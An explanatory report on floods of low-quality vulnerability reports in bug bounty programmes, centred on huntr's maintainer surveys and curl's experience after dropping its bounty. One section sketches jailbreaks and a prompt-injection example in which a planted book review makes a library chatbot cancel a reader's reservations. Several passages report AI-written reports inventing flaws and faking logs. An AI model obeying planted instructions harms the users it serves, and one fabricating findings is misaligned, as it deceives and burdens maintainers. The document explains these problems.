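# Low-quality report floods in bug bounties, and whether AI jailbreak bounties will draw them too

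## How bounty programmes work and who checks the reports

A bounty programme is a standing offer to pay outsiders, called hunters, for reporting security flaws under published rules. Netscape pioneered the practice in 1995 (Akgul, Eghtesad et al., 2023, *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*). Google, Apple and the US Department of Defense are among those that now run one. Some organisations take reports directly, but many use a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which lists programmes, passes messages between hunters and organisations and, for a fee, supplies staff to read the reports first.

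A programme pays only for results, so a hunter who searches for a month and finds nothing earns nothing. But anyone may submit a report to an open programme, and somebody has to read each one. There are few good hunters. Walshe and Simpson, in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, counted almost 72,000 submissions on HackerOne by early 2019, of which the top 100 users had sent 40,690.

AI companies have begun to offer bounties for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get an AI model to produce what its safeguards should block. This section starts with the older kind of report, about flaws in code, because the rules and habits of bounty programmes developed around it.

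### One report, from discovery to public record

Suppose a hunter is testing a company's photo-sharing site and notices that the address of every private album ends in a number. Changing the number opens somebody else's album. The hunter confirms this with two accounts of their own, then reports what goes wrong and where, with a proof of concept (code or steps that let a reviewer reproduce the flaw).

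The next steps vary by company. GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, has published its procedure in unusual detail. Under GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, the platform's staff first triage the report, which means checking whether it is real, new, in scope and serious. If the steps are unclear, they ask the hunter for more information. If the report holds up, it passes to a GitLab security engineer on rotation, who usually trusts the platform's check but may repeat it when the severity is in doubt. Even a complete proof of concept can leave the engineer with work to do, because GitLab tells engineers to write a fresh test when a report relies on files that the hunter hosts, in case the hunter's version is malicious.

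The engineer then scores the severity, suggests a bounty and alerts the managers responsible for the affected feature, whose developers write the fix. Colleagues vote on the bounty, which needs one approval for a flaw of low or medium severity and two for a high or critical one. Hunters who report a flaw of medium severity or worse get part of the bounty at triage and the rest when the fix ships, though GitLab may pay early if 30 days have passed. GitLab normally makes the details public 90 days after the patch, by which time about half a dozen people, nearly all of them paid staff, have handled the report.

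The company usually also requests a CVE, a public identifier for the vulnerability. The CVE scheme dates to 1999, according to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The MITRE corporation maintains it with US government sponsorship, and MITRE and a network of authorised organisations assign the numbers. They can reject a request, and the company can dispute a number after it is assigned. If the company refuses to request a CVE or does not answer, MITRE accepts a request from the hunter, provided the claim looks unique and valid. NVD staff then add a severity score and a list of affected versions, but by April 2026 they aimed to do this only for flaws that attackers are known to exploit and for software that is critical or used by the US federal government.

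A CVE carries no money. Hunters can cite it as a credential, however, and that gives them a second reason to file.

### The same report at a volunteer project

A large company has a product security team to handle vulnerability reports; *The Distributed Open-Source Vulnerability Ecosystem* (2026) gives Siemens, Microsoft and Red Hat as examples. In an open-source project, that team "may simply consist of the core maintainers", the people who look after the project, according to GCVE's *Practical Guide to Vulnerability Handling and Disclosure*. If the album flaw were in a free photo program with three volunteer maintainers, whoever read the report might also have to reproduce the flaw, fix it and publish the warning. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* advises such volunteers to write a security policy, set up private places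 to receive reports and develop patches, and find a contact who can assign CVEs.

Bounty money for open-source projects, if there is any, tends to come from outside the project. On huntr, maintainers judged the reports and the platform paid the hunters. The platform covered any GitHub project until late 2023 and only AI and machine-learning projects after that. Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2024), in *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review...*, surveyed maintainers who had handled bounty reports, most of them recruited through huntr. Of the 90 in the larger survey, 62 had no security background and 60 worked on projects with no sponsorship or public funding. The group rated hunters who chase money or CVEs as the hardest part of reviewing reports.

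Bounties for open-source reports are small. In *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports and Security Advisories*, Ayala, Tung and Garcia (2025) labelled 1,000 open-source reports by hand and found an average bounty of about $57 for a report with a CVE and $55 for one without. The reward for writing the fix averaged under $10. They put the average bounty on HackerOne at $1,000. In their wider set of 4,033 reports, maintainers closed about half within two weeks, and nearly a fifth took between one and three months. The set includes only reports that somebody reviewed and disclosed, so closing times across all reports are probably longer.

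In the same study, among reports that earned a CVE, maintainers said nothing, or no more than a thank-you, to 55% of those that relied on a video or screenshots, compared with 21% of those that relied on a specially built input file. Perhaps a flaw that shows up on screen is easier to confirm. Maintainers without security training may also find a video convincing and not investigate further.

Filippo Valsorda, who led the security team for the Go programming language, used to tell new members that they could not ignore vulnerability reports. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, he explains that maintainers may take or leave an ordinary bug report, but a researcher who reports a flaw privately has chosen not to publish it at once, and the project owes something in return. Projects can manage that courtesy well when reports are rare. The OpenJS Foundation's *AI is stress testing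 open source* points out that volunteers on community-run projects do not gain free hours when more reports arrive.

### Severity, scope and duplicates

Most code programmes express severity through the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, a scale from 0 to 10. In version 3 a score up to 3.9 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical. The reviewer answers a fixed set of questions, and each answer has a number. In version 3.1, when the damage stays within the flawed component, the base score is the sum of two parts, with a ceiling of 10:

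- exploitability = 8.22 × attack route × complexity × privileges needed × user interaction
- impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

In the photo album example, an attacker can work over the internet (0.85), the trick is easy (0.77), it needs an ordinary account (0.62), and the victim does not have to click on anything (0.85). These values give an exploitability score of 2.835. The attacker can see all the private pictures (0.56) but cannot alter or delete them (0 and 0), so the impact score is 3.595. The total of 6.43 rounds up to 6.5, a medium flaw. If the hunter claims that no account is needed, the account value rises from 0.62 to 0.85 and the total rises to 7.5, which is high. Walshe and Simpson found average payouts of $786 for medium flaws and $2,610 for high ones in their 2018–19 data. One disputed answer could therefore change the payout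 by more than a thousand dollars, and the reviewer has to check it.

NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that CVSS is "not a measure of risk". A base score describes the flaw itself and doesn't account for how many people run the software. The database's staff also assume the worst when a vendor withholds details, so a flaw with no public details gets a 10.0.

A programme's scope is the list of systems and flaw types it will pay for. Under the early 2025 version of its general web rules, Google accepted flaws that substantially affect the confidentiality or integrity of user data on its sites. It excluded websites that vendors run on its behalf and newly bought companies for their first six months, and it typically would not pay for a trick that only logs a user out. Google also adjusted the reward for the quality of the writing, from half the standard amount for a poor report to one and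 a half times that amount for an exceptional one. Its worked examples include $13,337 for a leak of users' saved addresses, which is closely related to the album flaw.

Only the first person to report an unknown flaw gets paid, a rule Google calls "first in, best dressed". *What do finding statuses mean on bug bounties?*, from another platform, Cantina, has a stricter definition of duplicates than most. It says two reports are duplicates if they share a root cause and a realistic attack path to the same impact. GitLab makes exceptions and pays a later hunter who shows that its staff wrongly dismissed an earlier report or that the flaw is worse than they had thought. Hunters cannot see the private queue, so ten of them may report the album flaw in the same week, and the company has to read all ten reports but usually pays for only one. The rule also rewards speed, so a hunter who stops to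 double-check may lose the bounty to one who does not.

Platforms discourage bad reports through a hunter's public record. The point values below come from HackerOne's *Report States*.

| How the report closes | Meaning | Change to the hunter's reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | A real flaw, now fixed | +7 |
| Duplicate | Already reported or known | +2, 0 or −5, depending on how the original closed |
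| Informative | Valid information that needs no action; often out of scope | 0 |
| Not applicable | No valid, reproducible flaw | −5 |
| Spam | No legitimate flaw, or abuse or advertising | −10 |

Other platforms classify reports differently. Intigriti's *Submission states & close reasons* has a separate label for out-of-scope reports, which count against the hunter, while duplicates count in the hunter's favour. These choices affect any statistic about report quality. The valid rate, which is the share of submitted reports that reviewers confirm as real flaws under the programme's rules, can change a good deal depending on how a platform classifies duplicates.

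### When the report is about a model's behaviour

A jailbreak is a way of getting an AI model to produce something its safeguards should block. For example, the company behind a library's chatbot might train it to discuss detective novels without ever naming the murderer. If a hunter finds a way of asking that gets the name out of it, that is a jailbreak, and the hunter can report it for a bounty even though nothing has crashed and no private data has leaked.

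A universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats the safeguards across a whole set of forbidden questions. The company may learn more from one report of a universal jailbreak than from two hundred reports of jailbreaks that each work on only one question.

Prompt injection is hostile text that hijacks an AI agent, a model that can take actions as well as answer questions. Suppose the chatbot can also manage book loans, and a stranger posts a book review containing an instruction to cancel the reader's reservations. When a reader asks for a summary of the reviews, the chatbot follows the instruction and cancels that reader's reservations. In a jailbreak the user tries to get round the rules, but here the stranger is the attacker and the user is the victim, having done nothing improper.

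The library's website may also have an ordinary security flaw. If changing a number in the web address reveals another reader's borrowing history, the flaw is the same as in the photo-album example, even though an AI company wrote the software. Google's general web rules covered the website of DeepMind, its AI laboratory, just as they covered YouTube.

The scoring system for code suits a lost reservation or a leaked borrowing history well enough, but not a jailbreak in which the model names a novel's murderer. The CVE scheme requires some effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability, and revealing the name harms none of them in the usual sense, so a plain jailbreak probably won't get its finder a CVE. The reviewer instead has to judge whether the name was a guess, whether the model would give the same answer again, and whether the reader could have found it on the last page. When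 the subject is dangerous, that last question concerns capability gain, which is how much a jailbroken answer helps a wrongdoer beyond the tools and information already available.

### Three kinds of overload

False reports can overwhelm a programme. For example, someone may report a vulnerability in a function that a photo program does not contain, and a maintainer has to trace the code to be sure. Fluent text from AI models makes this checking slower. *Respecting maintainer time should be in security policies* describes vulnerability reports as long as blog posts, with more than five headings. It takes longer to judge whether such reports are genuine.

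Accurate reports can also overwhelm reviewers if they barely matter or repeat one another. *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), published by CNCF, the foundation behind much of the open-source software in data centres, gives an example. If software already requires full administrator rights to run, showing that it can do what an administrator can do does not reveal a vulnerability. Each such report may still take hours or days to evaluate. Both these reports and false ones are low-signal, meaning that they take up review time and provide little or no useful information.

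A project can also be flooded with true and useful reports. Suppose 40 reports arrive in a month and each takes four hours to check. Checking them all takes 160 hours, roughly one full-time job, whether or not they are real. If only two are real, the project has spent 80 hours on each discovery and might reasonably stop accepting reports. If all 40 are real, checking takes only four hours per flaw, but the maintainers now have 40 repairs to make. Reputation penalties and stricter filters can reduce the number of false reports, but they don't help a project that has more real flaws than its maintainers can fix. A careless filter would make matters worse by rejecting serious findings, which now arrive mixed in with poor ones.

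Will programmes that pay for jailbreaks be overloaded with reports in the same way as programmes that pay for flaws in code? If so, will the problem be false reports, trivial and repeated ones, or more genuine jailbreaks than the companies can fix?

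## What maintainers on huntr said about hunters

Researchers had studied hunters and bounty platforms for years before anyone surveyed the open-source maintainers who read the reports. Ayala, Ngo and Garcia ran two surveys and a set of interviews, mostly with maintainers who had used huntr. Huntr's unusual arrangement for payment and review helps explain many of the maintainers' complaints.

### Who paid and who reviewed

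Huntr, founded in 2020, divided the jobs of judging reports and paying for them, both of which a company does itself when it runs its own bounty programme. Under huntr's *Terms of Service*, the platform set and paid the bounties, using its own money or its clients'. It could do this even for a project whose maintainers had never registered. A hunter filed a report on the site, huntr passed it to the maintainer where it could, and the hunter earned the bounty once the maintainer confirmed the flaw. Huntr's staff also validated reports in some programmes. If a hunter and a maintainer disagreed, huntr might mediate informally but otherwise stayed out of it.

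Maintainers who accepted the terms agreed to check reports "promptly", but huntr didn't pay them for checking. They could earn a separate bounty for writing the fix, usually a quarter of the hunter's bounty, which averaged less than $10. They earned nothing from false reports, because there was nothing to fix.

Huntr could also issue CVEs, and Protect AI, the AI security company that bought huntr in August 2023, said it had quickly become the world's fifth-largest issuer. Ayala, Tung and Garcia write that huntr needed the maintainer's permission to assign a CVE unless the project was among the most popular 40% on GitHub. A hunter could therefore earn both a bounty and a CVE by filling in one form. Since the bounty averaged only about $55, some hunters may have cared more about the CVE.

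The maintainers whom Ayala, Ngo and Garcia recruited through huntr had mostly used the platform before Protect AI narrowed it to AI and machine-learning projects. With that change, huntr honoured older bounties on other projects only for reports validated by 30 November 2023. It promised the remaining projects help with triage from Protect AI's security staff and bigger bounties, with up to ten times the usual amount for flaws that let an attacker read or alter a model or its training data.

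### How the researchers ranked the complaints

Between January and March 2024, 51 maintainers who had each confirmed at least one flaw through huntr answered a free-text survey. They listed the benefits and challenges of reviewing reports, the platform features they found helpful and the features they wanted. The researchers sorted the answers into 40 categories, 12 of which were challenges. One challenge was "diverted focus", meaning that hunters focus on money or CVEs rather than on software security.

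From February to May, 90 maintainers rated all 40 headings on a five-point scale. Over the same months, the researchers interviewed 17 people from the first survey for an average of 53 minutes each.

Averaging the ratings would have been risky, because the step from 3 to 4 on such a scale may not mean the same as the step from 4 to 5. The researchers used only the order of each person's ratings. If a maintainer gave diverted focus a 5 and spam a 3, diverted focus won that comparison. Twelve challenges make 66 pairs to compare for each person. A Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams, then finds the set of numbers that best accounts for all the wins and losses. Each challenge gets one number, called its worth and written π, and the 12 worths add up to 1. The modelled chance that a maintainer rates challenge j above challenge k is:

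p(j above k) = πj / (πj + πk)

Ayala and colleagues obtained these results for the challenges:

| Challenge | What it means | Worth | People who listed it (of 51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted focus | Hunters care about money or CVEs | 0.141 | 12 |
| Pressure to review | Hunters push for fast approval | 0.113 | 12 |
| Testing difficulties | It is hard to write a test for the fix | 0.112 | 5 |
| Overstated severity | The report exaggerates the flaw | 0.096 | 9 |
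| Low-quality or spam reports | The report is poor or worthless | 0.094 | 22 |
| Validating impact | It is hard to judge the practical harm | 0.085 | 11 |
| Finding a fix | The repair is hard to find or write | 0.079 | 7 |
| Reproduction difficulties | The maintainer cannot easily repeat the flaw | 0.079 | 10 |
| Time-consuming | Reviewing takes many hours | 0.066 | 10 |
| Knowledge gaps | The maintainer lacks security knowledge | 0.054 | 10 |
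| Duplicate reports | Several people report the same flaw | 0.043 | 6 |
| Lack of communication | Hunters and maintainers do not talk enough | 0.038 | 6 |

For diverted focus against spam, the formula gives 0.141 / (0.141 + 0.094) = 0.60, so we would expect maintainers to rate diverted focus as the harder problem six times out of ten. The figure is 0.77 against duplicates and 0.56 against pressure to review. Diverted focus ranked first, but its lead over the next few challenges is modest. The gap between overstated severity and spam is so small that, with 90 people rating, we can conclude almost nothing from it.

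Two of the 12 challenges, testing difficulties and finding a fix, mostly arise when a report is valid, so filtering out spam would do little to reduce them. One interviewee received reports from fuzzing, which means feeding a program junk input until it breaks, and struggled to turn that input into a repeatable test. Another could not find a proper fix and removed the feature instead.

### Why spam came fifth

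Low-quality or spam reports were the most frequently listed challenge in the first survey. Twenty-two people listed them, compared with 12 for diverted focus, but the raters ranked them fifth.

The two surveys' results may differ partly because they measured different things. People answering an open-ended question write down what comes to mind, which is often whatever happens most. Bad reports can be common but easy to close, while even one hunter who writes every day to ask for a decision is harder to deal with.

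Another possible reason comes from the interviews, in which ten of the 17 interviewees blamed the mass of poor reports on hunters who wanted bounties or CVEs. If the raters thought the same way, they may have scored this motive above the poor reports it leads to. The wording could also have raised the motive's score, since a tired maintainer will probably find it easy to agree that hunters care about money rather than security.

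The ranking also depends on how complaints were divided into headings. Complaints about bad reports fell under at least three: low-quality or spam reports, overstated severity, and duplicates. Their combined worth is 0.233, well above the 0.141 for diverted focus, so a single heading for "reports that waste my time" might have come first. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that maintainers mind hunters' motives more than they mind bad reports. The interviews are more useful for showing how those motives lead to bad reports.

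### How chasing a bounty changes a report

Eleven of the 17 maintainers Ayala and colleagues interviewed had received reports that overstated the severity. One said reports were "almost guaranteed to be high severity", because hunters would choose the maximum for every answer and see whether the maintainer let it through. In the example of the photo site with guessable album addresses, honest answers give a CVSS score of 6.5. Choosing every maximum raises it to 9.8, which is critical, and the maintainer then has to find and dispute three wrong answers. Seven interviewees had noticed reports that assumed the attacker already had an administrator's powers. Six, however, thought hunters' ratings were right or close to it.

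One maintainer described sprees in which four or five people reported the same bug at once. Some maintainers tried ignoring duplicates, but two interviewees found that this only brought more, so they acknowledged and closed each one. Another maintainer received two reports of the same real flaw and had to credit the one that arrived first, although the second was better written and included code and screenshots.

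Maintainers also worried about what a hunter might do while waiting. Three interviewees called hunters pushy, and two had felt threatened. One wondered whether a hunter who got no immediate reply might publish the flaw or exploit it. Three had seen a flaw become public before they had agreed to disclosure. In one case the details came out on the same day as the patch, just before the Christmas holidays. This worry may explain why pressure to review ranked so high even though most interviewees reported no bad experience with disclosure. A maintainer can't tell from a first message which hunters will wait, so they have to take the risk seriously every time.

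Some reports were poor. Interviewees mentioned a corrupt screenshot that hid the bug it was supposed to show, and hunters who cited a random line of code. Two maintainers suspected that some hunters were students or beginners, and one of the two was unhappy to be teaching them. Another maintainer worried that, because of bounties, even people who emailed the project directly might now expect to be paid.

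Maintainers were in a weak position to resist hunters who wanted a CVE. Eleven of the 17 had little or no understanding of how CVEs are published, although 14 worked on projects that had at least one CVE. Two believed that the hunter alone decided whether a report should get a CVE. One interviewee, who cared only about fixing the problem, called CVEs a "very weird incentive".

### What maintainers valued

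In the first survey, 33 of the 51 maintainers also listed better security for their project as a benefit, more than listed any other benefit or drawback. When 90 maintainers rated the benefits, private disclosure ranked first with a worth of 0.155, followed by having many eyes on the project (0.142), detailed reports (0.138) and better security (0.124).

Three interviewees said that outside attention had uncovered old bugs, some of them in the code for ten years. Others had learned enough from the reports to change how they wrote and reviewed code. Two had seen a hunter become a regular contributor to the project. One called the hunters "very professional" and was glad that nobody had tried extortion. All 17 interviewees wanted to find time for reports of real flaws.

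Outside the study, Mautic, which makes open-source marketing software, also spoke well of huntr. When huntr dropped general projects in 2023, Mautic had to find another way to receive reports, and its announcement called huntr a "trusted partner".

The maintainers did not object to rewards as such, but they seem to have wanted the money to go to better work. They rated a points system for hunters who submit valid reports as the most helpful feature. The features they most wanted were a way to ask security experts for a second opinion (0.163), then better records of hunters' reputations and more financial incentives (0.145 each), including bonuses for high-quality reports.

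### What hunters said about their own motives

Maintainers have to guess why a hunter sent a report, but Akgul and colleagues asked the hunters. In 2019, 56 hunters listed what they liked and disliked about bounties. A second group of 159 people, which may have included a few from the first, then rated the answers. Akgul and colleagues also interviewed 24 hunters. Ayala, Ngo and Garcia later borrowed their method.

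Money was the top benefit, with a worth of 0.191, followed by learning at 0.170 and enjoyment at 0.140. Making other people more secure came eighth out of ten, at 0.062. By the same formula as before, a hunter would rate money above making others more secure about three times out of four, so the maintainers guessed correctly to that extent. But a hunter would rate money above learning only 53% of the time, and hunters who are there to learn can also send poor reports.

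Reputation came ninth, at 0.048, and only gifts such as T-shirts ranked lower. Earlier researchers had suggested that it might matter about as much as money. The result casts some doubt on reputation penalties as a remedy for bad reports, though hunters said that a good record brought invitations to private programmes. It is weaker evidence about CVEs, because Akgul and colleagues defined reputation as platform points and a following, and did not list CVEs separately. A hunter who wants a CVE to show to an employer might have counted it under career benefits, which came sixth at 0.091.

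Interviews with the hunters also help explain the waves of duplicates. Eighteen of the 24 learned by reading published reports, and four mentioned that people reuse what they read. One said that everyone takes the attack from a report and tries "to score the same issue on different programs". This is a reasonable way to learn, and earning money this way takes little effort, but the maintainers of those other programs can receive several copies of the same report in a week.

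Hunters and maintainers disagreed most about communication. Hunters ranked slow or missing replies as their biggest problem, followed by disappointing decisions, such as a lowered severity. Maintainers ranked lack of communication last and pressure to review second. Both groups are probably describing the same delay. For example, a volunteer who reviews reports on weekends might feel rushed by a midweek message from a hunter who has waited days for a reply and a bounty.

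These hunters may not be the ones who annoyed the maintainers. Akgul and colleagues found most of their raters by writing to people with a recent public bug report on HackerOne or Bugcrowd. People who had sent only junk reports would rarely have been among those contacted, so their motives remain largely unknown.

### How far to trust the survey

The maintainers were also a selected group, since everyone in the listing survey and the interviews had confirmed and patched at least one real flaw through huntr. Maintainers who received only false reports, or who gave up reading them, could not take part. This probably made the benefits look larger and the spam less serious than they were across the platform.

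Many participants also had little experience with reviewing reports. The median number reviewed was two, and Ayala and colleagues chose interviewees who had reviewed more than that. Duplicate reports and the time reviewing takes both ranked low as challenges, but someone who has seen two reports has had little chance to experience either. Maintainers of a project that gets 40 reports a month might rank them quite differently.

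For the rating survey, the researchers invited maintainers from 612 huntr projects and from another 509 that had used HackerOne, Bountysource or other programmes. The worth of 0.141 for diverted focus therefore describes open-source maintainers with some experience of bounties, not only huntr's users. This makes it less likely that the complaint was about one badly run website, and the figure can't be attributed to huntr's way of splitting payment from review.

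The researchers collected opinions but did not count reports, which is the biggest gap. Their results can't show what share of huntr reports was false, or whether that share was rising. The 4,033 disclosed reports that Ayala, Tung and Garcia studied can't fill the gap because they exclude reports that nobody reviewed. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, did count their reports and saw the share that were valid fall.

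The surveys are also from early 2024, before AI-written reports became common. At the time, 13 of the 17 interviewees were mostly hopeful that language models would help with bounty reports. Maintainers valued detail in a report, partly because it suggested the hunter had done some work. That signal has since weakened. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) found that reports involving AI tend to be more complete but are not necessarily more valid.

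### Apache refuses reports from huntr

Huntr was sold again in July 2025, to the security company Palo Alto Networks. On 30 June 2026 it stopped accepting reports about open-source software and turned to contests in which hunters attack AI systems that it runs. Huntr said the burden of triage on maintainers was a major reason. Its announcement, *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI*, also listed delays, duplicates and arguments over CVSS scores, much the same complaints that maintainers and hunters had made years earlier. Under huntr's *Participation Terms*, its own staff now typically do the checking. Hunters whose open-source reports were still waiting at the end of July received no bounty.

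The Apache Software Foundation, which looks after hundreds of open-source projects, also decided in 2026 to refuse reports from huntr. It had never promised to read them, since they bypassed its own reporting process, but it had occasionally looked at them as a courtesy. Then, according to the foundation's *huntr.com discontinued*, "the volume exploded and the quality imploded". The foundation suggested two possible causes, the closure of other bounty programmes and the spread of AI writing tools. It also complained that huntr had no good way to manage the reports automatically. It told huntr about the decision and got no reply.

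Apache's experience allows a rough comparison between huntr reports and those sent by other routes, which the surveys could not make. By then most of the reports Apache received by any route involved a language model, so AI use alone does not explain why it found the huntr reports especially "sloppy". The bounty is an obvious possible cause, but Apache published no counts, and hunters on huntr may also have skipped the documents explaining what each project treats as a security flaw. Apache now asks them to check their reports against those documents and resubmit through its official channel, which offers no bounty.

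## What happened at curl when the money was removed

Unlike Apache, curl's maintainers have published counts of the security reports they received both while they paid bounties and after they stopped, which makes the project the nearest thing to an experiment on bounty money. Curl is a data transfer tool that runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers, with an estimated 30 billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, works on it full time and has blogged about its security reports for years.

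### The bounty years

The bounty opened on HackerOne in April 2019. The curl team first paid hunters from donations to the project. Later, the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that raises money from large companies, paid them. Rewards ranged from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk by Stenberg. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg counted 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards. That is more than $1,100 per flaw, about twenty times the average that Ayala, Tung and Garcia found for open-source reports.

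In earlier years, a little over 15% of reports were valid, so the team read about seven reports for each real flaw. In 2025 the rate fell below 5%, or more than 20 reports per flaw. The team was receiving three or four reports a week that autumn (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). At that pace, the team would wait about two weeks for a real flaw at the old rate and nearly six weeks at 5%.

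Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) quotes an estimate that maintainers spend two to eight hours on each report. If that holds for curl, the time spent reviewing reports for each real flaw found rose from between 13 and 53 hours to at least 40, and perhaps 160 or more.

Bad reports had also become harder to reject. Stenberg used to compare them to stupid spam, because the senders had only searched the code for suspicious patterns and he could dismiss their claims quickly. Later he began to receive what he calls "AI slop". In December 2023, a hunter sent a neat report of a memory error in curl, written in good English and with a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes and found nothing. He asked the hunter where the error was, got several invented answers, and closed the report that afternoon. In May 2025, another hunter reported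 an attack on HTTP/3, a newer web protocol, and attached a proof of concept and a log from a debugging tool. The report named a function that curl does not contain, and the log was fake.

### What the team tried first

The team first added a question to the submission form asking whether the hunter had used AI. Brockmeier reports that this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. The team had no sure way to catch a false answer. Bans failed too, because a banned hunter could open a new account the next day. Stenberg wrote that HackerOne's reputation penalty was only a small nudge to someone who lost points once at a single project.

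The team also ridiculed senders in public, which discouraged some of them, but the reports kept coming. One person Stenberg exposed said it had "ruined" their professional life, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. Stenberg defended the practice as one of the better ways to teach people not to report flaws they can't reproduce.

These penalties work best on people who expect to come back under the same name. Stenberg says that most people who report flaws to a project like curl have never sent it anything before, and that many use pseudonyms. A first-time reporter with a throwaway account could hope for $10,000 and had almost nothing to lose. Some people suggested charging a fee for each report, but Stenberg thought it simpler to drop the bounty.

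### The money goes, and the false reports fade

The curl team ended bounty payments on 31 January 2026 and moved reporting to GitHub, which hosts curl's code, the same day. The team wrote in its notice, *The curl bug bounty*, that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems. On 4 February Stenberg posted that, judging by early data, the change "may not make much difference". Later that month he found that the flow of reports had "dried out substantially".

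GitHub was poorly suited to handling the reports. It emailed each private report in full, which is not secure, and the team could not publish rejected reports or label the AI-written ones. On 1 March the team went back to HackerOne, still without paying for reports. Stenberg wondered whether this would bring back the flood of low-quality reports.

After curl removed the money, it received more reports, and they were much better. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was "not a problem anymore". Hunters had used AI for almost every report, yet about 15 or 16% were valid, according to the same post. Reports were arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 11 April. By late May the team was getting more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026).

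| Period | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Valid rate | Reports per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years to spring 2022 | 129 | 17 | 13% | 7.6 |
| Bounty's start to about the end of 2023 | 415 | 64 | 15% | 6.5 |
| 2025 | 3–4 a week by September | not given | below 5% | more than 20 |
| Spring 2026, unpaid | about one a day | not given | 15–16% | 6 to 7 |
| One batch from an AI scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 11% | 9 |

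By the spring of 2026, the share of valid reports had returned to its old level, and the maintainers were more overworked than ever.

### Why accurate reports exhausted the team

The team can close a report once it shows the report is false, but a true report leads to more work. Stenberg has to judge how serious the flaw is, write a patch, find out when the mistake entered the code and draft a public advisory, discussing each step with the hunter and the rest of the team. He also copies the fixes into older versions of curl for paying customers, which took 55 patches for the October 2026 release.

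At the 2025 rates, the team confirmed fewer than one vulnerability every five weeks. In the spring of 2026 it confirmed more than one a week. Over most of 2026, about 43% of reports described what Stenberg calls "just a bug", a real error that doesn't endanger anyone. If about 15% were vulnerabilities, roughly two in five reports were neither. Stenberg says invented flaws had almost disappeared, so most of the rest were probably duplicates or complaints about behaviour that curl's manual already describes.

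Telling a bug from a vulnerability takes time. AI models are good at finding errors but bad at judging whether they matter, though Stenberg says human hunters have the same trouble. A model may find that curl misbehaves when several options are combined in an order no real program would use, and the maintainers still have to work through the combination before dismissing it. The reports now run to hundreds of lines and often repeat themselves. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, his slides for an October talk, Stenberg (2026) says each report takes hours to days of work, and better reports take longer. Several people also run the same tools on the same code and report the same flaw. Whenever the team publishes a set of fixes, other researchers give them to their own AI models to look for anything the team missed.

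Some people have told Stenberg to ignore AI-written reports. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he replies that a real vulnerability endangers users no matter how someone found it. A few maintainers also sell support for curl, and their contracts require them to provide secure releases. The team can't simply refuse a CVE for a minor flaw, because the person who reported it can appeal and someone else may assign the number.

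In May Stenberg was spending nearly all his working days on reports, and his wife worried about his hours for the first time. The team accepted no vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August, except from customers with support contracts. Stenberg wrote afterwards that the maintainers felt relieved within days and went back to features and documentation they had neglected. No company bought a support contract to get round the pause.

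Few reports arrived in August, but the pace then picked up. Stenberg's email of 18 September said the team had published 45 CVEs so far in 2026 and had at least 20 more on the way. In May, the team had expected 55 for the whole year. One of the new flaws was the first of high severity since October 2023, and a researcher at the AI company Anthropic had found it. About ten reports a day arrived over one weekend in October and the days after it. If each took two to eight hours to check, the security team, which had seven members a year earlier, would need 20 to 80 hours for each day's reports.

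In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg described the key maintainers as "brought to the brink". From 26 October, the team asked bug hunters to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub, where anyone could help assess and fix them. Attackers can now read about these flaws slightly earlier, so the team still handles high-severity and critical ones in private.

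The team had also signed up for OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source projects for flaws. On 5 November the service sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg sorted them into five vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, three that were not bugs and one that was completely wrong. Following the advice in that last report would have created the flaw it described. The 11% valid rate for this batch is not quite comparable with the earlier figures, because the team had by then become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

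In the week to 21 November, the team received eight new reports, none of them a vulnerability. By 5 December, it had received 25 more findings from Anthropic's scanner, all of low severity, and postponed them until after its next release. Stenberg wrote in an email that day that 19 CVEs were waiting to go out with that release, and that reports were still numerous but harder to count now that most went to GitHub.

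### How much of the change was due to money?

Within about two months, the curl team stopped paying bounties and moved to another platform, and the AI tools that hunters used got much better. Stenberg suggested that the drop in February might have come from the move to GitHub, or from senders who had not yet found the new address.

Curl's return to HackerOne helps separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the platform. From March, hunters could file reports on the same site as in 2025, but for no reward. If HackerOne itself had attracted the false reports, they should have returned when curl did, but they did not.

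Better AI is harder to rule out as a cause of the improvement. Someone who asked a chatbot for a vulnerability might have received an invented one in 2025 and a real one, with a working proof of concept, a year later. Stenberg polled other maintainers on social media, and people from dozens of projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Django, said they had seen the same rise in good AI-assisted reports. Not all of those projects had dropped a bounty that winter, so the reports would probably have improved to some extent even if curl had kept its bounty.

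However, false reports continued at some other organisations after the tools improved. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended its bounty payments in April 2026 because of the number of illegitimate AI-generated reports, according to heise online's *Due to AI*. That same month, Stenberg declared the problem over at curl, which no longer paid for reports. Nextcloud's experience, like the Apache Software Foundation's trouble with huntr, suggests that money still attracted bad reports, though neither organisation said what share of its reports were valid.

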